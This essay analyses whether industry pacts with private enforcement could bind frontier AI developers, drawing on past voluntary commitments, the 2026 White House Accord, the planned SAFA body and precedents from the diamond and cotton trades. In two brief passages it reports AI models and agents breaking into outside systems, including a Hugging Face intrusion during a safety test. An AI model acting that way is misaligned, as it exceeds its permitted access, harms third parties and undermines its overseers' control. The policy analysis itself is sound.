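# Can industry pacts with private enforcement bind frontier AI developers?

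## What makes an industry pact binding

An industry pact is a written set of rules that competing companies agree to follow. Banks, advertisers, film studios and distillers have all adopted such pacts. Many pacts follow a scandal or disaster, according to an Oxford University study that Deborah Majoras, then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, cited in a speech, *Self Regulatory Organizations and the FTC* (2005). The study suggested that without the pact, direct regulation would have followed. Some pacts rely only on the members' word. Others add private enforcement, in which a body that the members set up by contract investigates and punishes breaches in place of a court or regulator.

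Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, have made a series of voluntary safety commitments since 2023, which are public promises that no law requires. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning something more formal, a standards body of their own without government oversight, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that its rules would cover how developers test a model before release, how they report safety incidents and how outside auditors earn a certificate, but nobody had yet set out its enforcement powers. Those powers matter because every company that agrees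 to a burdensome rule also has a reason to break it. For example, a developer that skips a slow test gets its model to customers before rivals that run the test.

### Four kinds of arrangement

A bare public promise is the weakest way for a company to commit itself. The White House Accord, which six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is an example. The signatories accepted internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized one of the terms as "police yourselves". A company that breaks such a promise may get bad press, but it owes no penalty, and nobody has the job of deciding whether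 it kept its word.

A self-declaration is a company's own statement that it follows a rule, and it need not have been checked by anyone else. For example, the maker of an electric kettle might sign a document stating that the kettle meets a named safety standard. The international standards organisation ISO (2004) sets general requirements for such documents, which it calls a "supplier's declaration of conformity". ISO classes them as first-party attestation, in which the supplier vouches for its own product, and distinguishes them from the attestations that certification bodies issue.

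A self-declaration exposes a company a little more than a promise does, because "we ran these tests on this model" is already true or false on the day of signature, while "we will test our models carefully" is hard to prove false. A false declaration can also lead to legal action. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (BBB National Programs, 2026) notes that the FTC has already taken action over unsubstantiated claims about AI products under ordinary consumer protection law. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes, so it has an interest in the subject. However, a law against deception only prohibits a company from lying about its tests and does not require it to run any.

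Under a contract with penalties, the companies give a sanctions body, which is a committee or board, the power to decide whether a member broke the pact and what it must pay or lose. A contractual penalty is a sum that a party agrees in advance to pay if it breaks the contract, so the sanctions body has to establish the breach but not how much harm it caused. Breaking a safety rule may cause no harm until there is an accident. The most important example for AI is the Swiss banks' agreement on due diligence (the Swiss agreement, or CDB), in force in successive versions since 1977. Due diligence here means a bank's checks on who its customer is and who really owns the money. Under the Swiss Bankers Association's *Agreement on the Swiss banks' code of conduct* (2018), each bank contracts with the association, its trade body, to make those checks, and a board that the association appoints can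 fine a bank that fails to.

The fourth arrangement is the self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members, often under a regulator's supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI on the same model in July 2026. SAFA also takes FINRA as its model, but without the supervising agency. Stan reported that the developers had wanted federal oversight until a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

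SAFA would lack a government backstop, meaning a public authority that can step in if the private body fails or that makes membership compulsory. Not every real arrangement clearly has or lacks one. The Swiss agreement is a private contract, yet FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, approved its 2020 version, according to the Swiss Bankers Association's *CDB 20*. Before citing the Swiss banks as proof that private contracts work, one would need to know how much the regulator contributed.

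### The parts of a pact that constrains its members

Regulators who have watched many such schemes tend to list similar features of a good one. The list that Ohlhausen (2015), then an FTC commissioner, gave in *DSEF Self-Regulation and Consumer Protection Panel* included clear requirements, widespread participation, active monitoring, effective enforcement and sufficient independence from direct industry control. She drew it from experience, not from a statistical comparison of successful and failed schemes. Still, each item has a plain reason behind it, and five parts matter most to whether a pact binds anyone.

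A pact's duties have to be precise. A Swiss bank must verify a customer's identity in any cash transaction above 15,000 francs, so an auditor can check the file for proof of identity. If the duty were to "manage serious risks responsibly", an auditor would not know what to look for, and an accused company could always argue that it had complied.

For a pact to bind, someone must be able to find breaches. Companies rarely see what their competitors do internally, and they have little reason to report themselves. The Swiss banks gave the task to outside audit firms, which check a sample of new customer relationships and must report within a month any breach that is more than minor.

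The judge must be independent of the accused. In Switzerland a majority of the board's members must be independent, although the association appoints them all. Majoras argued that a self-regulator also needs enough resources, and enough distance from its members' lobbying and funding, to measure their conduct objectively and impose sanctions. She described a conflict between its aims of regulating well and having as many members as possible, since a heavy fine on a large member puts the second aim at risk. This conflict is likely to be sharper in a body with three founders than in one with hundreds of members, because losing one founder could take away a third of its income.

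A binding pact needs a penalty that the offender cannot simply decline to pay. The Swiss board can fine a bank up to 10 million francs, and if the bank refuses, the association takes the case to an arbitration tribunal in Basel. Agreements can also survive without a judge or a fine. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when each side keeps to it only as long as it expects to gain more by continuing than by ending it. Each side decides for itself whether the other has cheated, and its only remedy is to quit. That can work between two firms that see each other's conduct clearly, but it works less well when breaches are hard to see or when one firm's withdrawal would release all the others from a rule that protects the public.

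Lastly, members need a reason not to leave. Majoras observed that where participation is voluntary, those who truly object to the restrictions "can avoid them entirely". The Swiss contract does little to stop banks from leaving, since they may withdraw at the end of a contract year with three months' notice. The main reason they have stayed must therefore be something other than the penalty clauses.

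### The deterrence condition

A short inequality shows how these parts depend on one another. It adapts the reasoning of the economist Gary Becker, who proposed in *Crime and Punishment* (1974) that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Applied to a pact, a member complies when

**p × (F + V + R) > G**

where

- p is the chance that the member is caught and punished,
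- F is the fine,
- V is the value of membership that the member stands to lose,
- R is the loss of reputation,
- G is the gain from the breach.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would gain $100 million by skipping a required safety test and releasing its model a few months early. If it is punished, it pays a $300 million fine, loses a membership worth $50 million, and loses another $50 million in business because the finding of guilt is public, for a total of $400 million. If the chance of punishment is one in two, the expected cost is $200 million, twice the gain, and the developer runs the test. If the chance is one in ten, the expected cost is $40 million and the developer skips the test, even though the fine is three times the gain. If the pact could raise only the fine, it would need a fine above $900 million to deter the breach at a one-in-ten chance of punishment.

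p can be low even when the auditors and the sanctions body each seem to work tolerably well. Suppose the auditors discover half of all breaches, and the sanctions body finds against the member in half of the cases they bring. Multiplying the two rates gives a p of one quarter. The expected cost is then exactly $100 million, and the developer no longer expects to lose anything by cheating.

A developer can also avoid the fine if it is free to leave the pact. It can resign, wait out a short notice period and then skip the test openly. The fine, F, no longer applies because the developer is no longer a member. It loses the $50 million value of membership, V, for certain, and perhaps $20 million in reputation, assuming that resigning looks better than cheating. This $70 million loss is smaller than the $100 million gain from skipping the test, so the developer leaves. Even a $3 billion fine would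 not change this result, because the developer never becomes liable for it. Only the value of membership, the reputational loss from leaving and the length of the notice period can deter a member from leaving. A long notice period can help at least where the gain is a head start, because a developer that has to wait a year before skipping the test may have lost the head start by then.

V and R also depend on how the members design the pact. A member risks V only if the sanctions body can suspend or expel it. R shrinks if the body keeps its findings confidential. The Swiss board's members, for instance, must keep strict confidentiality and may tell the public about their decisions only as far as banking and professional secrecy allow. If G is larger than the sum of F, V and R, even perfect detection will not make the pact binding.

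The inequality is a simplification, and it can mislead in both directions. It treats doubling p and doubling the penalties as equivalent. Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the probability of conviction affects the number of offences more than changing the punishment does, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained why. Their experience was with criminals, so it is only weak evidence about companies. Companies also sometimes comply when the inequality does not hold. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, US environmental inspectors seldom visited plants, rarely punished the violators they found and imposed fines that were small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms mostly complied. Habit, the staff's own principles and fear of stricter rules later may all have contributed. A pact that fails the condition may therefore still hold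 for a time, but it would be unwise to count on this where the gain from a breach is very large.

### What the record of older pacts can test

Outsiders can seldom measure G or R, and a company has no reason to disclose them. For older codes, it is easier to observe how often the enforcing body found breaches, what offenders paid, whether members changed their behaviour and whether the rules later became law.

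None of the four answers is enough on its own. A code with no recorded breaches may have members who comply or auditors who miss violations. Fines may be large in total but still small compared with the profits from the conduct they punished. A change in behaviour is stronger evidence if companies outside the pact did not change in the same way over the same years. The passage of a law is the hardest to interpret, since legislators may copy a private code because it worked well or replace it because it did not.

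There are three views of what that record means for AI. The first is that companies can bind one another by private agreement, because each gains from its rivals' restraint and would lose something if expelled. The second is that private enforcement works only if a government backs it, because only a government can force unwilling companies to join and stop members from leaving when the rules start to cost them money. The third and most sceptical view is that pacts mainly protect their members from regulation, and that industry-financed oversight fails, in the words of *Many Failures*, the World Privacy Forum's history of privacy codes, "because industry does not want it to be effective".

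## What AI developers have promised and how far they kept it

Since 2023, AI developers have made several rounds of joint commitments to governments, and many have also published their own safety frameworks. None of these promises came with a sanctions body or a contractual penalty, so this short record shows how the companies behave when only their reputation and the prospect of regulation give them reason to comply. A pact with private enforcement would have to achieve better compliance than this to be worthwhile.

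### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's consent. They also agreed to help outsiders report security flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and publish what their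 systems can and cannot do. Finally, they agreed to prioritise research on risks to society and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these promises are so vague that a clear breach is hard to imagine. Under the seventh, for example, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and to protecting children. Even the promise of outside testing sets no minimum amount, so a company could argue that a few days' work by one expert had satisfied it.

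The scope was also narrow at first. The July text covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). Read literally, it imposed no obligations for a model slightly weaker than the best on the market. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own most advanced one, so it covered every company's new flagship models but still left out less capable ones.

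The White House set up no mechanism to monitor the companies or to tell the public what they had done, and only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. There was no penalty for a breach. The administration said that it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The commitments did not change when the government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

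### What the companies could show for the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how far the companies had kept these promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording, and scored all 16 signatories on every one. For the promise about model weights, for instance, they looked for cybersecurity practices covering the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff had access. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had met it. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses.

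Two members of the research team independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, or about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from ambiguous wording in the commitments. A sanctions body applying the same text would have faced the same difficulty, and an accused company would also have argued for the reading that suited it.

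The average score was 53.3%, and no company satisfied all 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7%, Meta 66.7% and Nvidia 50%. Those four and OpenAI later signed the White House Accord. The Accord's sixth signatory, Elon Musk's xAI, had not joined the 2023 commitments.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The lower one must be nearer the truth, because with eleven companies at zero and none above two thirds, the average cannot exceed 20.8%. The poor result is partly due to the commitment's design, since some signatories largely do not develop models and had few weights to protect,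 but this does not explain the score of Meta, which does develop them.

Scores were higher where a promise required little of companies or helped sell their products. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which customers want to know about anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92.2%, but many companies earned those points simply because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did averaged 83.9%. Scores were much lower for the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34.4%, with eight companies at zero.

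The study measured what the companies had disclosed, so a score of 53.3% does not mean that they broke almost half of their promises. A company can keep a promise without disclosing it, or claim to have kept one that it broke.

A company may comply without saying so. For example, a developer that monitors its staff for signs that someone is copying model weights has a good reason not to describe the system publicly, because doing so would help a thief avoid it. But if the developer discloses nothing, it scores zero. Anthropic was the only company whose documents indicated such a programme, though others may well have had one. The companies had never agreed to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting.

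A company may also break a promise that its documents suggest it is keeping. It can publish a good policy on access to its weights and then leave old accounts open for months without readers of the policy knowing. The scoring rules were generous here too, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child protection organisations, although its message encryption hides child sexual abuse from its own checks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies control their own scores by choosing what to publish.

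The study also cannot show what the commitments caused. A developer that was already testing its models in June 2023 gets the same point as one that began because of its promise. Wang and colleagues recommended that signatories publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to show what they had changed. Several companies did publish accounts of their progress, and Anthropic set up a page matching each of its commitments to an action. The researchers did not always accept such accounts. Meta said it had met the promise on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but they gave it credit only for public reporting, not for sharing anything beyond that. Salesforce pointed to a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. These disputes are minor, but they show that a company judging its own promise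 can count it as kept on evidence that outside researchers do not accept.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical reports on safety practice, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, but these figures cannot separate its effect from differences in the kind of company that joins, so they are not clear evidence for self-regulation. The members include the largest developers, which have more staff to write safety documents and whose business fits the commitments best. The first seven signatories also outscored the eight that joined in September 2023, by 69% to 44.6%, and the researchers suspected that the first group's ordinary business practices were closer to what the commitments described.

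### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The next promises were more specific. At the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. This promise at least had a competent outside body ready to check it, but the institute depended on the companies for access.

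Sixteen companies then signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The group was more international than the one at the White House. According to Wang and colleagues, it included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

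Each company promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks. As Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* describes it, the company would set the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and would not develop or deploy a model it could not keep below them. Severe risks might include helping someone acquire biological weapons. The companies were to publish the details before the next summit, in Paris. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025.

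Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework on time, but it was much harder to tell whether the framework was any good, because each company chose its own thresholds. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on shared thresholds. The companies' commitments gave no one the power to rule that a company had broken them, and they set no penalty for doing so.

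The Midas Project (2025), a group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their promises, checked the results soon after the deadline. It found that most of the sixteen companies, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise as described. This test was strict, because a company could publish a framework and still fail for missing one element.

A looser test is whether the company published a framework at all. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organisation METR, counted twelve companies that had done so by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Ten were from the original sixteen. The other six, IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, were not on the list. xAI was, but it had published only a draft in February 2025 and did not release a finished version until August.

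The companies that missed the deadline got some critical press but faced no other consequences. The two host governments that had announced the promises did not publicly hold the late companies to account in any formal way. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was last revised on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, when officials added new signatories. A company could therefore stay on the official list whether or not it had delivered. Jimmy Pham of the Midas Project called on governments and civil society to ensure that companies do not profit "from the reputational benefits of safety promises" without following through.

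Ten of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments wrote and published the document they had promised, which no law required of most of them when they signed. That is a better record than people usually assume for such promises, at least for the part that outsiders could check.

### Frameworks that companies can rewrite

Some developers had published such frameworks before Seoul, the first in September 2023. Under a typical framework, the company tests a model for a dangerous capability, such as giving useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. If the model crosses a threshold set in advance, the company must add safeguards before it releases the model, and sometimes before it trains a stronger one. The safeguards may include tighter security around the weights or filters that block dangerous requests.

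These documents are more precise than the 2023 commitments, but the company usually sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the model has crossed it. It can also amend the document, and two leading developers have done so to loosen their promises.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to allow itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the danger to the public whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm. Before making a change, it would confirm that the risks had shifted, announce that it was adjusting its requirements, and satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, but it makes all of these judgements itself.

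Anthropic's change went further. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the company had promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped this unilateral promise in a new version of the policy in February 2026, which separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

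Both companies made much the same argument, that a burdensome safeguard does less good when rivals do not share it. The argument has some merit, and if it is right, it is a reason to want an agreement that binds all the rivals at once. But any company that finds a promise inconvenient can make the same argument, and it can change the promise without convincing anyone outside the company. In terms of the deterrence condition, rewriting a framework resembles resigning from a pact with no notice period, because the company loses only some reputation. It also avoids being accused of breaking its word, because the old rule no longer exists by the time it would have applied.

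Developers have also published safety reports late or not at all, and have relied on definitions to defend this. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, describing the release as experimental, but did not publish its first report on the model, a short document called a model card, until 16 April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a separate safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. Neither excuse is absurd, since companies do release trial versions and minor models. But in the 2023 commitments, developers promised reports on significant new models without settling whether trial versions count, and they could use the same defence under a contract that left this unclear.

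### The White House Accord of September 2026

The most recent joint promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, came from the companies. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, proposed it and circulated the draft, according to press accounts summarised by Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’*. Two people familiar with the meeting said that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and administration officials helped to shape the text. Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with the president of OpenAI and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments, did not sign, although Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the lunch where the others agreed the accord.

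The text is one page long and sets out four layers of controls and audits, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces almost in full:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not break into other systems, as models from several signatories had recently done.
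2. **An internal team.** A team within the company makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the other three layers and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

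This structure is sensible and resembles how a large bank organises its own risk management. It goes beyond the 2023 commitments because it gives specific people the task of checking. However, the auditor checks whether the controls work "as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so a developer with weak controls that work as designed could pass. The findings go to the company's own directors, and the accord does not require anyone to share them with the public, the government or the other signatories. If the board committee ignored a bad report, a rival might never learn of it.

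The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, so common rules may come later. They accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and said they would take them in any case.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but safety advocates replied that this is not the same as enforceable (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). The text states no consequences for a company that ignores it. On the day of the signing, Trump also promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). That promise made the threat of regulation less credible, and this threat is one of the usual reasons companies honour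 voluntary codes.

Experts disagreed about its worth. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw it as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that anyone should put so much faith in self-policing while models were breaking into outside systems. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before. To that extent, signing committed them to little that was new.

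The signatories and the administration disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it a start. According to Basu, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated the work as finished.

The accord originally had no timetable. A few days after the signing, Trump announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). By mid-October, the task force was telling AI companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December, it met the six signatories and agreed dates with them.

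By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

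The accord's dates make it easier to check. On 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without one will have visibly missed a deadline. The FTC, whose chairman helps lead the task force, might also take action for deception against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor. This is the strongest government pressure behind any of the joint promises.

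The pledges are voluntary, and the deadlines mostly concern preparations. The pledge on the board committee is worded more weakly than the rest. Companies only aim to hold a meeting, so one that doesn't hold it has arguably kept its word. The auditors may also start work before the minimum standards are ready, because those are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A developer could therefore meet every deadline and release several new models before any auditor had completed a report.

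## The view that companies can bind one another by private agreement

The joint promises since 2023 left each developer to judge its own conduct. Supporters of private enforcement would give that job to a body with power over every member's money or standing, without waiting for a law. One of their arguments is that a contract is faster, since companies can bring it into effect by signing it and can amend it when the technology changes. According to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a White House plan for a joint public and private regulator stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

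The companies also employ many of the people who know how to test these models, and they own the computers that large tests require. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind argued in July 2026 that a standards body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, "to attract world-class technical talent" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). A contract can also bind companies in different countries, whereas a national regulator's powers mostly stop at its country's borders.

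Finally, one developer's accident can hurt its rivals. During a safety test, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository of open-source code, and the incident raised concern about AI agents in general. A worse accident could lead to strict laws for all developers, including the careful ones, or frighten their customers.

These reasons to want private enforcement do not show that it works. The best-known evidence that it can work comes from two trades that the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein studied.

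### Diamond dealers and cotton merchants

*Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) described the New York Diamond Dealers Club, the most important diamond trading club in the United States. Its 2,000 members often sold stones on credit, and a handshake with a few customary words made a binding contract. A buyer who took a stone and did not pay could ruin the seller, and a lawsuit in New York could take three years. Every member therefore agreed in writing to take disputes with other members to the club's arbitrators. A member who went to court instead faced a fine or expulsion.

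Members brought about 150 disputes a year and settled most of them before judgment. The arbitrators were dealers themselves and had to decide within ten days of a hearing. They could order more than compensation, and in one case a dealer who had wrongly accused another of stealing a stone had to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to charity.

The club kept the dispute and its outcome secret as long as the loser paid. If he did not pay within ten working days, the club posted the decision and his picture on its premises and informed the other bourses in its twenty-member world federation. Each bourse had agreed to enforce the others' judgments as far as local law allowed, so a defaulter in New York could lose his business abroad almost at once.

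The club used publicity to punish a refusal to pay, not the original breach. A dealer who lost a case could protect his reputation by paying, so paying was usually cheaper than refusing. An AI pact that published every finding immediately might deter more breaches, but offenders would have less reason to accept the penalty.

*Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein, 2001) describes a similar system among American cotton merchants and textile mills. At the Memphis Cotton Exchange, cases from 1978 to 1991 took 39 days on average from filing to decision, and the slowest took 84. A merchant who ignored an award could lose his membership, and the merchants' associations publicised expulsions widely. They also sent circulars naming traders who refused to arbitrate or pay.

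The cotton trade offers better evidence than the diamond trade that private punishment can work alone. Its system dates from the mid-1800s, and arbitration awards had no legal force before 1920. Until then, the associations could enforce awards only by expelling merchants and damaging their reputations. The system could hardly have survived that long if merchants had routinely refused to pay.

The cotton trade was much slower at changing its rules than at judging disputes. Merchants and mills had to approve changes to their joint rules, and an association official wrote in 1952 that this usually took at least a couple of years. AI developers with conflicting interests could face similar delays, which weakens the argument that private agreements are fast.

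### The conditions that made punishment work

Bernstein concluded from the diamond trade that private rules displace the law only where traders find it in their own interest to follow them. Several features of the two trades gave traders that incentive.

The most basic was repeated dealing. Bernstein used a model by the economist Robert Sugden in which two traders meet again and again. In each round, keeping a promise costs a trader c, and the other side's promise is worth b to him, where b is larger than c. If one cheats, the other cheats in the next round. Let q be the chance that there is another round. A trader who always keeps his word against an honest partner can expect (b − c)/(1 − q) in total, because 1/(1 − q) is the average number of rounds. A trader who always cheats gets b in the first round and nothing later. Honesty pays better when

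**q > c / b**

Keeping a promise is profitable if the chance of dealing again is above c/b, where c is the cost of keeping the promise and b is the value of the other side's promise. If keeping the promise costs $1 million and the other side's promise is worth $4 million, that chance must be above one in four. Bernstein's article prints the fraction upside down, as b/c, which cannot be right because b/c is larger than one and a probability cannot be.

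The traders also tried to preserve relationships worth keeping. Bernstein found that cotton merchants often responded to a breach by refusing to deal for a time or spreading a little gossip, and then resumed cooperating. The diamond club suspended members more often than it expelled them, since an expelled dealer had nothing more to lose and might sue.

Reputation only matters if other people hear about a breach. One cotton merchant told Bernstein that the trade knew of most serious breaches within a day. The Texas association also required members to report any unsatisfactory transaction to its secretary. It also helped that breaches were easy to recognise. The rules for sales from merchants to mills were mainly clear limits, such as ten business days for a complaint about quality, and used the word "reasonable" only once.

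Members also had a great deal to lose by leaving. About 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States passed through a club member, and a cotton merchant needed to belong to an association to trade internationally. Textile mills did not depend on their association in this way, and it did not expel mills that ignored arbitration awards. But merchants and banks heard when a mill ignored an award, and the mill then had to pay more for cotton or pay cash in advance, if it could buy any at all. The people an offender depends on can therefore punish it even when expulsion would not hurt it.

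Dealers will shun an expelled member only if the offence matters to them. In the early 1980s, the diamond club expelled a dealer named Martin Rapaport, officially for insulting the trade in the press. Bernstein says the real reason was that he published a list of diamond prices. Rapaport had not cheated anyone, so other dealers had no business reason to shun him. He challenged the expulsion in court, the club took him back in a settlement, and his price list became a standard tool of the trade.

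The diamond and cotton trades are an awkward precedent for an AI pact, because the victim of a breach was usually another trader, who knew about it and wanted his money. The main victims of a skipped safety test would be members of the public, who might not learn of it until after an accident. Customers have good reason to avoid a developer whose models fail at their work, but they may not care that it skipped testing whether those models could help someone make biological weapons.

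### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch by early 2027, would meet some of these conditions. Besides setting rules on testing, incident reports and auditors, it would turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, according to 李. It would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, so a developer could no longer decide for itself that a new model is not a frontier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1.

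The working group had not settled the membership rules or whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some in the group thought its resources might be too small. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reported that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who heads METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

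Incident reports and qualified auditors would provide some of the information about AI developers' conduct that gossip and circulars provided about cotton merchants. Common standards would make breaches easier to recognise. But without enforcement powers, SAFA would be like a cotton association that sent out circulars but never expelled members.

Such powers become more necessary as the companies ask more of one another. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies agree to limits on developing increasingly powerful models, according to *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (do Rosario, 2026). Such a limit could burden a developer far more than filing an incident report, so the developer would be much more tempted to break it.

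### A mutual insurer owned by the developers

A mutual insurer is an insurance company owned by its policyholders. Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist proposed one for frontier AI companies in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026). It would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. They argued that existing liability law is not enough, because courts are slow and lack expertise, and most cases end in a settlement between lawyers without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

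Supporters of this view draw on an old model. In 1752, Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance mutual in Philadelphia, a crowded city of wooden houses where a careless owner could burn down the neighbours' homes too. The mutual encouraged building in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment, according to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*.

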